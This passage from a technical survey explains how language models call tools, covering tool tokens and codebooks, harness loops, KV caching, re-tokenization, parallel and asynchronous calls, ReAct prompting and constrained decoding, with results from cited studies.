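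The design works less well with very large tool collections. Fang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolWeaver* that covering the ToolBench benchmark would add nearly 47,000 tokens, one for each tool, to Llama-3-8B's vocabulary of 128,256. The extra memory is manageable, at about 385 million parameters in a model of 8 billion. A harder problem is that most pairs of tools rarely appear together in the training data, so the model has little chance to learn which ones belong together.

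ToolWeaver instead identifies each tool by a short sequence of shared codes. A weather tool might be 1–1 and an air-quality tool 1–2, where the first code stands for outdoor conditions. To assign the codes, Fang and colleagues convert each tool's description into a vector and find the closest entry in a first codebook. They subtract that entry and match the remainder against the next codebook. An extra term in the training objective encourages similar codes for tools that often appear in the same tasks. With $L$ codebooks of $K$ entries each, $L \times K$ new tokens can identify up to $K^L$ tools, so two codebooks of 256 entries would cover 65,536 tools with 512 tokens.

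With this saving, a sequence is no longer automatically guaranteed to belong to a tool, and 1–9 might not. Fang and colleagues restore the guarantee with a prefix tree, a branching list of all valid sequences. While the model is choosing a tool, the software blocks every code that would produce a sequence outside the tree.

### Giving a new token a meaning

A new token needs an embedding before training starts. Random numbers are the simplest choice, and ToolWeaver uses them for its codes, but they place the token nowhere in particular among the words the model knows. A common alternative is to average the embeddings of related tokens. Shi and colleagues did this for SimpleTool's markers, and *GRAFT* also derives its starting values from each tool's text. For a tool called "weather forecast", a builder could average the embeddings of "weather" and "forecast":

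$$w_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_{\text{weather}} + w_{\text{forecast}})$$

The model multiplies each embedding by the same hidden state, so the new token's score is the average of the two words' scores. After the softmax, its probability is the geometric mean of the two words' probabilities. If "weather" has a probability of 4% and "forecast" 1%, the new token starts at 2%. The new token is therefore more likely in passages about weather even before training, which only has to refine this tendency.

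Li and colleagues average the tokens in a tool's name or description, and also stop the embedding from drifting too far during training. If $W_\tau^0$ holds the starting values, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \lVert W_\tau - W_\tau^0 \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second term holds the embeddings in place. Too high a value leaves them little room to learn how the tool is really used; too low a value lets them overfit a small training set. On mathematical problems, this improved accuracy by about 3% over ToolkenGPT.

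### Adding a tool later

Better starting values speed up training, but each new tool still requires a new token, examples of its use and another training run. That is manageable for a fixed set of calculators, but not for a service whose customers connect their own tools.

*Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tool tokens with a search and kept the language model frozen. Before each new token of the answer, a small trained network uses the model's hidden state to score whether to call a tool. If the score passes a threshold, typically 0.5, two other networks turn the text so far and each tool's description into vectors, and the system picks the tool that matches best. Adding a new tool requires only a description. The system still can't call a tool that doesn't exist, because it always picks from the list.

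Wu and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 on questions that involved 1,836 tools, 837 of which were absent from the training data. On the tools seen in training, Chain-of-Tools chose correctly 35.1% of the time, compared with 23.8% for ToolkenGPT. On the unseen tools, Chain-of-Tools scored 10.4%, which is far above chance but much too low for a working product. ToolkenGPT has no tokens for the unseen tools, so it could not choose any of them and scored 0.0%.

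Harmony and Kimi K2 avoid the problem by spelling out tool names, but the model may then write the name of a tool that isn't available. Software can prevent this the way ToolWeaver blocks invalid codes. According to vLLM, Moonshot AI's own service for Kimi K2 restricts generation to the tools in the current request. With this restriction, a spelled-out name is as sure to be valid as a dedicated token, and a developer can add a tool by describing it in the prompt. One token per tool is still worth considering for a large, rarely changed collection whose descriptions would take up too much of the context window.

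## Pausing generation, running the tool and inserting the result

Whatever the notation and delimiters, the software around a model repeats the same few steps for every call:

```
tokens = encode(prompt)
for step in range(max_steps):
    output = generate(tokens, stop_at=[end_of_call, end_of_turn])
    tokens += output
    calls = parse(output)
    if not calls:
        return visible_text(tokens)
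    for call in calls:
        problem = validate(call)
        result = problem or execute(call, timeout)
        tokens += encode(format(result))
report("step limit reached")
```

### From the stop condition to the tool

Generation normally stops at the delimiter that ends a call, but it can also stop at the output length limit, possibly in the middle of an argument. If that argument is the new content of a file and a lenient parser closes the unfinished JSON, the tool saves an incomplete file. The software should therefore check why generation stopped before it runs the tool.

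The parser may find a complete call, no call, or text that begins like a call but cannot be parsed as one. The pseudocode would treat a malformed call as a final answer. A real harness should send the model an error message or regenerate the turn.

Validation checks that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right names and types, and that the user has permitted the action. A call can pass all these checks and still be ambiguous. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes Simple Strands Agent, a harness for coding agents. If a call is meant to replace text that occurs several times in a file, the harness rejects it and returns an explanation so that the model can make a more precise request. After a successful edit, the harness returns a list of the changed lines, so the model has less need to reopen the file.

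Tool calls need a time limit. In one version of this harness's shell tool, the model sets the limit, and the guidance suggests 5 seconds for listing a directory and 200 or more for a test suite. A call that times out may still have taken effect. For example, a payment service may have charged the card before the connection failed. The harness should therefore report the outcome as unknown and not repeat the call automatically.

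The loop also needs a cap on the number of steps. Schick and colleagues allowed Toolformer one call per input, so it could not keep calling tools without writing anything. This risk was real for models of that period. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) had Llama 2 write 500 short biographies with access to a question-answering tool. With one call allowed, only one biography contained no facts. With unlimited calls, 54 contained none, and the average number of facts fell from 42 to 19.

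Current agents need a much higher cap. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) analysed 153,951 model calls from ten months of everyday work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. One user message led to 3–5 model calls at the median, but 27–34 at the 90th percentile and around 100 at the 99th. A cap of 20 would have interrupted the agent's work on at least a tenth of user messages.

### Where the result goes

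| Placement | What separates the result from the model's text | What a reader sees if the software hides nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the call's brackets: `[Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29]` | Its position between the arrow and the closing bracket | The call and its result in mid-sentence |
| In a marked span: `<result>0.29</result>` | Delimiters of its own | The call, the tags and the result |
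| In a separate message with a tool role | A role marker, usually with the call's identifier | A separate entry in the conversation |

Brackets mark a call compactly, but brackets in the tool's result can easily break the format. If an encyclopedia search returns a passage with a footnote marker such as `[1]`, the call seems to end at the footnote. The software has to replace or remove those brackets before it inserts the passage.

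A marked span avoids this problem if its delimiters are special tokens and the software encodes the tool's output as ordinary text. With plain tags, a web page that contains `</result>` can still close the span early. Clear boundaries also help in training, because loss masking requires identifying every token that the model did not write.

Chat models normally receive results as separate messages. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* abbreviates one such exchange like this:

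```
U [R C TC] T [R C TC] T [C] U
```

U is a user message, R is reasoning, C is chat text, TC is a tool call and T is a tool response. Each pair of brackets encloses the output of one request to the model, so the record shows exactly what the model wrote. Inside the model's context, however, a role is only a few more tokens, so the model treats a tool message differently from a user message only to the extent that it was trained to.

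Separate messages suit assistants and agents, which can end a turn to wait for an answer, but not a model that has to insert a single number in the middle of a sentence.

The software usually removes a mid-sentence call before showing the text to a reader. Toolformer's example then becomes "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." If the application displays text as the model writes it, the software must hold back everything from the opening bracket until it knows whether a call follows. It should delete the call only from the displayed copy, because the model still needs the result in its context. A reader may want to know where a figure came from, so the application can show the source in a note or link.

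### Empty, failed and oversized results

A bare empty string is a poor result, because it could mean that a search found nothing, that a command succeeded silently or that the tool crashed. Simple Strands Agent therefore returns the command, a status, an exit code (the number with which a program reports how it ended), the output and any error text. A result with those fields might look like this:

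```
command:   pytest tests/
status:    error
exit code: 1
output:    collected 212 items
           <response clipped>
           FAILED tests/test_dates.py::test_leap_year
           1 failed, 211 passed
error:     (none)
```

Here the tool ran correctly, but the code it was testing failed. The exit code alone can't show this, because `pytest` also returns a nonzero code when it fails to start. A harmless outcome can also look like an error. For example, the search program `grep` exits with code 1 when it finds no match. A model that sees all the fields can tell these cases apart, though it may still respond badly to a failure.

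Long output can fill the context window. Simple Strands Agent removes the middle of it, because the end often holds the failure summary or final test result. If a command times out, the harness returns any partial output. The harness also instructs the model to send the output of long-running commands to a file and inspect the file afterwards, so the full text remains available.

Gupta and colleagues tested the harness on 66 combinations of model and benchmark for which the developer had published a score, and it matched or exceeded 61 of those scores. They tested the harness as a whole, including its prompts and editing tools, so the result doesn't show how much the feedback format contributed.

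### Several calls at once

When a model writes several calls in one turn, each result needs the identifier of its call, because two calls may use the same tool. Execution order also matters. If one call creates a folder and another saves a file in it, running both at once may make the second fail. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, found that some providers encourage developers to run calls concurrently but don't specify how to handle conflicts or partial failures, while others only imply a fixed order in their example code.

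A cautious harness runs independent lookups together but runs calls that change data in the order the model wrote them. Feng and colleagues automate this rule by having developers label what each tool reads and changes. The software runs two calls together only if their labels don't conflict, and it runs unlabelled tools one at a time. If a call fails, the software cancels the calls that depend on it, lets the others finish, and reports which calls failed and which it cancelled.

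### Keeping the attention state

After each result, the model has to take the longer text into account. In every layer of the model, each token has two vectors, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares that token's query vector $q$ with all the keys $K$ and uses the scores to weight the values $V$:

$$\mathrm{attention}(q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

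Here $d$ is the length of a key. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they do not change when text is added at the end. Software can store them in a KV cache instead of computing them again.

Take a prompt of 2,000 tokens and ten calls, each of which adds 300 tokens of call and result. Without a cache, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the start, 2,300 after the first call, 2,600 after the second and finally 5,000 after the tenth:

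$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} (2{,}000 + 300k) = 38{,}500$$

With a cache, the model processes each token once, for a total of 5,000. The gap grows quickly with more calls. With 100 calls of the same size, the model would process 1,717,000 tokens without a cache and 32,000 with one.

Real agents depend heavily on this saving. In Zhang and Cao's data, the median call added about 1,400 characters to a context of 86,000 tokens in Codex or 123,000 in Claude Code, and caches supplied 94.1% of all input tokens. But cached state uses scarce memory, so providers don't keep it for long. About 55% of the pauses between user messages in Claude Code were longer than the cache's default lifetime of five minutes. A tool that runs for ten minutes can also outlast the cache.

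Changing an earlier token also invalidates the stored state after it, as *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) notes in its instructions for resuming after a tool call. If a harness puts the current time at the top of the prompt and updates it before every request, the model in the worked example again has to read about 38,500 tokens. For the same reason, it is better to shorten a long result before inserting it than to trim it several calls later.

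### How re-encoding breaks the cache

The pseudocode keeps the model's own tokens and encodes only the new result. Many agents instead send the whole conversation as text with every request, and the server encodes it again. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) explains that the cache compares token IDs, so text that looks unchanged can still fail to match if the new encoding produces different IDs.

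Suppose one request ends in " pipe" and the next adds "line". Zhang and Cao show that Llama 3.1's tokenizer produces two tokens if it encodes the pieces separately but one token if it encodes " pipeline" as a whole. With the single token, the stored state for " pipe" no longer matches the token sequence, and every later token shifts position.

The same thing can happen where a tool's result meets the model's text. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) examined the calculator annotations in OpenAI's school mathematics problems. Encoding the model's part and the calculator's part together changed the tokens at 19 of 8,564 boundaries. Each time, the tokenizer merged the equals sign with a decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result.

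Tool calls are more fragile than prose because they make a round trip through the parser and the chat template. The round trip changed the text of all nine examples that Dong and Qin constructed. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents that use a command line, also describes chat templates that delete the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. If a harness returns tool results as user messages, such a template deletes more of the history after every call.

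How many tokens the model must reread depends on where the first difference falls. Gupta and colleagues found that when gpt-oss runs on vLLM, rewriting a call normally affects only the latest turn, because the server rewrites older turns the same way each time and they still match. In the worked example, if the call makes up 100 of each 300 tokens and changes from its first token onward, the model reads ten calls twice. This raises the total modestly, from 5,000 tokens to 6,000.

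A sudden drop in cache use can also reveal a more serious fault. In Gupta and colleagues' runs, gpt-oss-120b's cache hits intermittently fell to zero mid-task because the server had turned malformed output into false tool calls. Once the team fixed this, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42% to 64.64%.

Encoding the whole text again takes time even when every token matches. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) measured a request to Qwen3-8B with 100,000 tokens already in the cache. The first new token appeared after 145 milliseconds, and tokenizing took 93 to 99 of those. Zhang and Cao's system stores the previous tokens and encodes only a small window around the new text, which takes about a millisecond. On busy servers, it cut the median wait for the first token by 16–34%. But its output matches a full encoding of the text, which may still differ from the tokens the model generated.

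Keeping the original token IDs and appending to them solves both problems. T1's developers call this "token-in, token-out". *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a framework for training agents, has a workaround for agents that send text. If the text of the history matches exactly, the framework replaces the newly encoded tokens with the original ones.

It is less clear how much re-encoding harms training. Dong and Qin found that it changed up to 5.2% of a model's outputs but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. When they deliberately split a tenth of the tokens, models trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs. The average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, but the uncertainty range included zero.

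### Writing the call faster

A cache saves reading time, but the model still writes the call one token at a time. If reading the new input takes $T_p$ and each output token takes $T_d$, a call of $N$ tokens takes about $T_p + N T_d$. SimpleTool's parallel generation reduces this to about

$$T_p + \max_i(N_i)\, T_d$$

where $N_i$ is the length of the tool's name or of one argument. The parallel streams add little work because a GPU spends much of each step loading the model's weights, and one load serves all the streams. Shi and colleagues measured an overhead of 8.2%.

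On a consumer graphics card, SimpleTool sped up calls by a factor of 3.1 to 4.5 for Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and by up to 9.6 in the most favourable comparison. A compressed 4-billion-parameter version took a median of 61 milliseconds per call, enough for 16 calls a second. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points for every model, but some individual scores fell. The 3-billion-parameter model, for example, dropped from 73.0% to 68.0% on one part of BFCL. Some of the average gain may come from the extra training in tool calling that SimpleTool requires.

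Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SchemaFill*, tested what happens when a model without such training fills in arguments independently. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the correct layout of each response and had it write every value without seeing the others. The share of responses that differed from the model's normal output rose from 3.0% after one value to 49.5% after eight, though a different value isn't necessarily wrong.

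SchemaFill keeps the parallel work and adds a check, using a technique called speculative decoding. The software guesses from the schemas which tools and arguments will come next, and a small draft model prepares values for them. The main model then reads a whole stretch of draft in one pass, which is much faster than writing it token by token. It keeps the draft up to the first token it would not have chosen, corrects that token and continues. Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary speculative decoding, which drafts only the next stretch of text, and with independent filling:

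| Method | Speedup on Glaive | Speedup on BFCL | Responses identical to normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speculative decoding (EAGLE-3) | 2.47× | 2.17× | 100% on both |
| Independent filling, with the layout supplied | 2.41× | 2.52× | 82.6% on Glaive, 62.4% on BFCL |
| SchemaFill | 3.73× | 4.05× | 100% on both |

SchemaFill is safer when one argument depends on another, because the main model checks each value in context. SimpleTool suits short, independent commands, such as those for a phone or a robot, when the builder can retrain the model.

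Neither method speeds up the tool. If a call takes 0.4 seconds to write and the tool takes 2 seconds to run, writing the call four times as fast reduces the total only from 2.4 to 2.1 seconds.

### Continuing while the tool runs

For slow tools, letting the model continue during the wait helps more. AsyncFC, a system by Feng and colleagues, does this with existing models and ordinary tool-calling APIs. When the model writes a call, the software starts the tool and immediately returns a placeholder. The model can then write further calls, including ones that take the placeholder as an argument. The software holds back any call that needs a missing value. When a result arrives, the software adds it at the next break between turns, in a message that links it to its placeholder. If the model can't continue without a result, it calls a function that waits for it.

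The possible gain depends on the task. Let $T_{\text{LLM}}$ be the total time spent generating text, $T_{\text{tool}}$ the total running time of all tools, and $T_{\text{cp}}$ the running time of the longest chain of calls that depend on one another. The best possible speedup is

$$\frac{T_{\text{LLM}} + T_{\text{tool}}}{\max(T_{\text{LLM}}, T_{\text{cp}})}$$

Suppose a model writes for 10 seconds and makes three 5-second searches, one of which needs the result of another. The task takes 25 seconds in sequence and 10 seconds with perfect overlap, a 2.5x speedup.

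Measured gains were smaller. On 300 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 1.40 times as fast with AsyncFC and solved 79.3% of them, compared with 79.0% without it. Just running calls from the same turn in parallel made it 1.04 times as fast. On web searches AsyncFC was 1.26 times as fast, but Feng and colleagues had combined pairs of unrelated questions to create work that could overlap. A chain of searches that each depend on the previous one would gain little.

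*Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026) points out that even with asynchronous execution, a finished result still enters the token history as a later event, and the model has to connect it with what it wrote before. This can be difficult with several tasks in progress. On *AsyncTool* (2026), a benchmark of such situations, GPT-5 scored 31% overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro 32%, although both scored around 90% at choosing the right functions. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Asynchronous calls are safest for actions whose output the model doesn't need for its next step, such as sending an email.

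## Getting calls from a model by prompting and by constraining its output

A model with no training in tool use can still write tool calls if its prompt demonstrates the notation, because language models tend to continue patterns in their context. According to Qwen's *Function Calling* guide for Qwen2, an experienced prompt writer should be able to get calls from any language model this way, though with varying accuracy and stability. Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens during generation, can enforce the notation but can't ensure that the model chooses a suitable call.

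### One prompt to ask, another to continue

In their 2024 work on biographies, Spataru and colleagues let Llama 2 ask questions in mid-sentence without training it to do so. They used two prompts with one example each. For Napoleon, a round went like this:

1. The first prompt asks the model to add question-answering calls to a text. Its example ends with the call: `Joe Biden was born in [QA(Where was Joe Biden born?)]`. The start of an article about Napoleon follows.
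2. The model continues the article with `was born in [QA(Where was Napoleon born?)]`.
3. The software sends the question to Atlas, a separate model that looks up documents before it answers, and gets back "Ajaccio".
4. The second prompt asks the model to complete a text by using the answers in it. Here the example goes on past the call: `-> Scranton] Scranton, Pennsylvania.` The Napoleon sentence follows, with `-> Ajaccio]` in the same place.
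5. The model writes "Ajaccio, Corsica."
6. The software deletes the call and starts again from the first prompt, with the finished sentence as the new text to continue.

The first prompt, which resembles the one Toolformer's developers used to annotate training text, shows the model how to ask a question. The second shows it how to use an answer. The software deletes the call from the model's context, so the model keeps only the part of the answer it copied into its sentence.

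The tool barely helped. With one call per biography, 43.9% of the facts were correct, compared with 44.6% without calls. With unlimited calls the figure rose to 54.4%, but the biographies were less than half as long. Llama 2 tended to get its early facts right and its later ones wrong, so the shorter length may explain much of the gain. Cutting a biography short once the model's repeated attempts began to disagree gave 64.8%, with about as many facts per biography as with unlimited calls.

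Spataru and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the model's poor handling of errors from the tool. The model also asked questions when it was convenient, whether or not it needed the information. Adding more examples to the prompt made the results worse. Sometimes the model finished a biography and then began a new paragraph about how to make API calls, which it could only have picked up from its instructions.

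Models can also copy irrelevant details from examples in the prompt. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an agent for chip laboratories whose developers tried including sample tool-use sessions in the prompt. The models often copied details such as job numbers from these sessions, so the developers went back to instructions without examples.

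### ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", adds a step that the biography prompts lacked, in which the model works out what information it needs. The model writes this reasoning as a thought, then writes an action, which is the tool call. The software runs the call and inserts the result as an observation. The cycle repeats until the model calls a tool named `Finish`.

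Yao and colleagues tested this on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, they put six worked examples in the prompt. One asks for the elevation of the area into which the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends. In condensed form:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
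|---|---|---|
| Find that area first, then its elevation | `Search[Colorado orogeny]` | An introduction that doesn't mention the eastern part |
| Look for the eastern part on this page | `Lookup[eastern sector]` | It extends into the High Plains |
| Find the elevation of the High Plains | `Search[High Plains]` | The name refers to two different regions |
| The one in the United States is meant | `Search[High Plains (United States)]` | A passage that gives the elevation |
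| The range is 1,800 to 7,000 feet | `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | None |

On a new question, the model writes the first two columns and the software writes the third. A thought only adds text to the context, which makes a sensible next action more likely. In this example, the fourth search depends on an ambiguity that nobody could have known about before the third search.

In the examples, an observation follows each action. As with Toolformer's arrow, the software therefore has to stop generation before the model makes up a result, because every later thought would build on it. The usual safeguard is a stop string, which ends generation as soon as the text `Observation:` appears. The Qwen2 guide likewise warns that generation has to stop at the result marker in its own template.

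A stop string made of ordinary characters can fail. In the chip-laboratory agent, Mixtral stopped correctly, but Llama 3 models ran past the word "Observation", probably because they split it into different tokens. The developers made a second template with "Response" and chose the stop string according to the model. Reasoning models may instead halt too early because they write the stop word while thinking, so the Qwen3 version of the guide advises against ReAct-style templates and recommends tagged JSON calls, which Qwen3's chat template already supports.

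### How much ReAct helped

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without tools, and with a version of ReAct in which the model wrote no thoughts. FEVER is a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
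| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, with the vote as a fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2% | 64.6% |

Thoughts improved the use of tools on both tests, but on HotpotQA the model still did slightly better without a tool. Combining ReAct with voting worked best. One combination used the vote if ReAct had not finished within a set number of steps. The other used ReAct if fewer than half of the model's 21 attempts agreed on an answer.

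A review of 50 wrong answers from each method on HotpotQA helps explain the mixed result. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. The search tool was deliberately weak. It needed the name of a Wikipedia page and returned only the first five sentences.

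*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later questioned the role of the thoughts, testing variations of the prompt on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. It attributed the model's success to how closely the examples resembled the new task, and found that small changes, such as replacing words in the examples with synonyms, could hurt performance. A builder who includes examples should therefore take them from the kind of task the model will face, and replace real names and numbers with obvious placeholders.

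The cycle is still in use. *ToolSelf* (2026) puts thoughts, JSON calls and tool responses each in their own pair of tags. *DeReAct* (2026) compares a newer agent design with a baseline ReAct prompt that requires exactly one thought and one action per response. That rule keeps the model from planning around results it doesn't have yet, but it also rules out parallel calls.

### A comparison with no tools at all

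By 2023, researchers had proposed many ways to prompt models to use tools, usually with evidence that the tool helped. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) checked those gains under common conditions, giving every method the same search engine or calculator. They ran 342 experiments with GPT-3 and three Google models on two sets of knowledge questions and two of calculation problems. They also wrote new examples in case the models had seen the published ones in training.

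Three of the five methods used the tool during generation. Inline calls worked as in Toolformer, but with examples in place of training. Self-Ask had the model break a question into simpler ones and search for each. Interleaving used every sentence of the model's reasoning as a search query. The other two, Check & Fix and RARR, had the model write something first and then used the tool to correct it. With five examples in the prompt, the largest model, Flan-PaLM-540B, scored as follows on the knowledge questions:

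| Method | When the model gets search results | MuSiQue, F1 score | StrategyQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Never | 33.4 | 84.3% |
| Inline calls | While writing | 24.4 | 74.2% |
| Self-Ask | While writing | 23.1 | 71.2% |
| Interleaving | While writing | 21.3 | 78.6% |
| Check & Fix | After each step | 33.2 | 80.8% |
| RARR | After the full answer | 35.1 | 81.2% |

F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Only RARR beat the model without tools, and only on MuSiQue. Across all the models and datasets, tools brought no general improvement, even on questions about obscure subjects, where search should help most. For knowledge questions, correcting the model's text afterwards worked better than searching during generation. For calculations, neither approach was clearly better.

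With most methods, the model called the tools in over 90% of cases, but it often called them badly. In a sample of 50 errors, it had given the tool the wrong input in about 60% of the search errors and 80% of the calculator errors. The search engine itself caused only about 10% of the search errors.

The inline method did poorly on MuSiQue partly because the software inserted long passages into the middle of the model's reasoning. When a separate prompt first condensed each search result into a short answer, the method's score rose from 24.4 to 32.8, close to the score without tools. The same change slightly lowered accuracy on StrategyQA.

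One set of results shows how earlier studies could have overestimated the benefit of tools. On school mathematics problems, the smallest model, Flan-UL2, scored 26.2% with inline calculator calls and 27.2% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and no tool. With the calculator prompt but the calculator switched off, it scored 5.6%, and comparing against that score would make the calculator appear to help a lot. The fair baseline is the best prompt without a tool, which may be very different from the tool prompt.

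Jacovi and colleagues also found that using tools multiplied the number of prompt tokens by 5 to 10 and the number of generated tokens by 2 to 5. The prompt figure includes the same text again each time the model resumes after a call, so a KV cache would avoid much of that computation.

### What has changed since 2023

The main change is that models now learn tool formats in training. Yao and colleagues had already shown the effect of such training with two smaller versions of PaLM. When these models were only prompted, ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful examples per method, it was the best, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. Qwen2's pretraining included two tool templates, one based on ReAct. With such models, a developer normally supplies only the tool definitions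 and doesn't have to explain the notation in the prompt.

Prompting has also become a way to produce training data. *WebDancer* (2025) used a ReAct prompt to sample sessions, then drew training data for its web-search agent from them.

The tasks have changed as well. The 2023 datasets contained questions that a model could often answer from memory or by careful arithmetic, and Jacovi and colleagues warn that some of them may have been in the models' training data. An agent that repairs software has no comparable baseline without tools, because it can't read the files or run the tests. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence about few-shot prompting with the models of that time, but weak evidence about current models that have trained on tool use. Its method of measuring how well a model does without a tool is still worth copying before adding one.

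### Blocking invalid tokens

Prompts alone can't guarantee a usable call. The Qwen2 guide lists several mistakes a model can make even with the correct template: it may add an explanation around the call, write a Python dictionary instead of JSON, or write valid JSON that doesn't fit the schema.

Constrained decoding prevents these errors at the point where the program picks the next token. The software keeps track of its position in a grammar, a formal description of all permitted outputs. At each step, it works out which tokens could come next, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule, which written out in full is

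$$p_{\text{masked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[v \text{ is valid}]}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the token is valid and 0 if it isn't. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a model has written `"unit": "` in a weather call, and the schema permits only Celsius and Fahrenheit. To keep the example small, let each unit be a single token and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

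| Next token | Model's probability | Valid? | After masking | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `kelvin` | 0.50 | No | 0 | 0 |
| `celsius` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| `fahrenheit` | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |

The model can no longer write an invalid unit. But if the user asked for kelvin, the call is now valid but has the wrong unit, and it does not show that the constraint blocked the unit the model would otherwise have written.

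Masking can also favor a value the model finds unlikely, because it checks only the next token. Imagine a `city` argument that accepts only "San Francisco" and "Oakland". The model starts with "San" 60% of the time, and in 95% of those cases it would continue with "Jose". The other 40% of the time, it writes "Oakland". The mask allows "San", because a valid name begins that way, and then blocks "Jose". The call therefore contains "San Francisco" 60% of the time, although the model would have written that name only 3% of the time without the mask.

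An alternative is to compare complete outputs:

$$p_{\text{aligned}}(x) \propto p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a valid output}]$$

In the example, this gives "Oakland" a probability of 0.40 / 0.43, or 93%. Lee and colleagues note that sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it. If the list of cities is short, a builder can avoid much of the problem by putting the permitted values in the tool's description, which the model reads before it starts to write.

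### Switching the constraint on at the delimiter

If the grammar covered the entire response, the model could only write calls. An assistant also has to reason, talk to the user and sometimes answer without a tool. Current systems therefore leave the output free until a trigger appears, usually the delimiter that opens a call. XGrammar's *Advanced Topics of Structural Tag*, the documentation of a widely used constraint engine, describes the switch: the software permits any text until the trigger, then applies the grammar of the matching tag. For a typical response, the rules change in this order:

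| Part of the response | What the model may write |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Anything, up to the tag that ends the reasoning |
| Ordinary text | Anything, including an opening tool-call tag |
| Tool name | Only the names of tools in the current request |
| Arguments | Only text that fits the chosen tool's schema |
| End of the call | Only the closing tag |
| Text after the call | Anything again, or another call |

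Models use different tags and put the parts in different orders. XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning* covers ready-made layouts for particular models. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), a post by the engine's developers, adds that a layout can ban certain strings from a part, for example to keep reasoning tags out of the final text.

The software has to turn the tool definitions into a grammar before it can apply them. When every request has the same tools, it can do this once and store the result, but agents often change their tools from one request to the next. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that the new version prepares tool grammars more than six times as fast as earlier methods and adds almost no delay during generation.

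The model still decides whether to write the trigger, so it can skip a call it should have made. It can also activate the constraint by accident. If the trigger is an ordinary string, the grammar forces the model to complete a real call even when the model is only quoting that string.

### What a valid call guarantees

NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* lists three benefits of the method: calls always match the syntax the parser accepts, the software can make arguments follow the tool's schema, and it can limit each response to one call. A grammar can also restrict the tool name to those declared, as the "Enforcer" in Moonshot AI's service for Kimi K2 does.

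These guarantees don't cover a call that the output limit cuts short, and they are only as strict as the schema. A field of type "string" accepts any text, so a date field with that type will accept "next Tuesday" unless the developer specifies a date pattern that the engine can enforce.

A grammar can't ensure that the model picks the right tool or values. A call to `get_weather` for Paris, Texas, is valid even if the user meant Paris, France. Required fields can add to the problem. The Qwen2 guide notes that the model sometimes invents a required argument instead of asking the user for it. Once a constrained call has begun, the model must fill in every required field and can't stop to ask. A developer can let the model avoid inventing a value by making the field optional or by allowing a value such as `unknown`, which the harness then turns into a question for the user.

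### Whether format requirements make models less accurate

Some developers avoid constrained decoding because they worry that it makes models reason less well. Lee and colleagues tested this by separating any effect of the format instruction in the prompt from any effect of the mask applied during generation. They gave a model the same prompt with and without the mask and compared both results with a free-text answer.

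They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four models available through APIs, and requested answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Three of the tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The table shows the average change in accuracy on those tests, in percentage points, with the models' extended thinking switched off:

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced by a mask |
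|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
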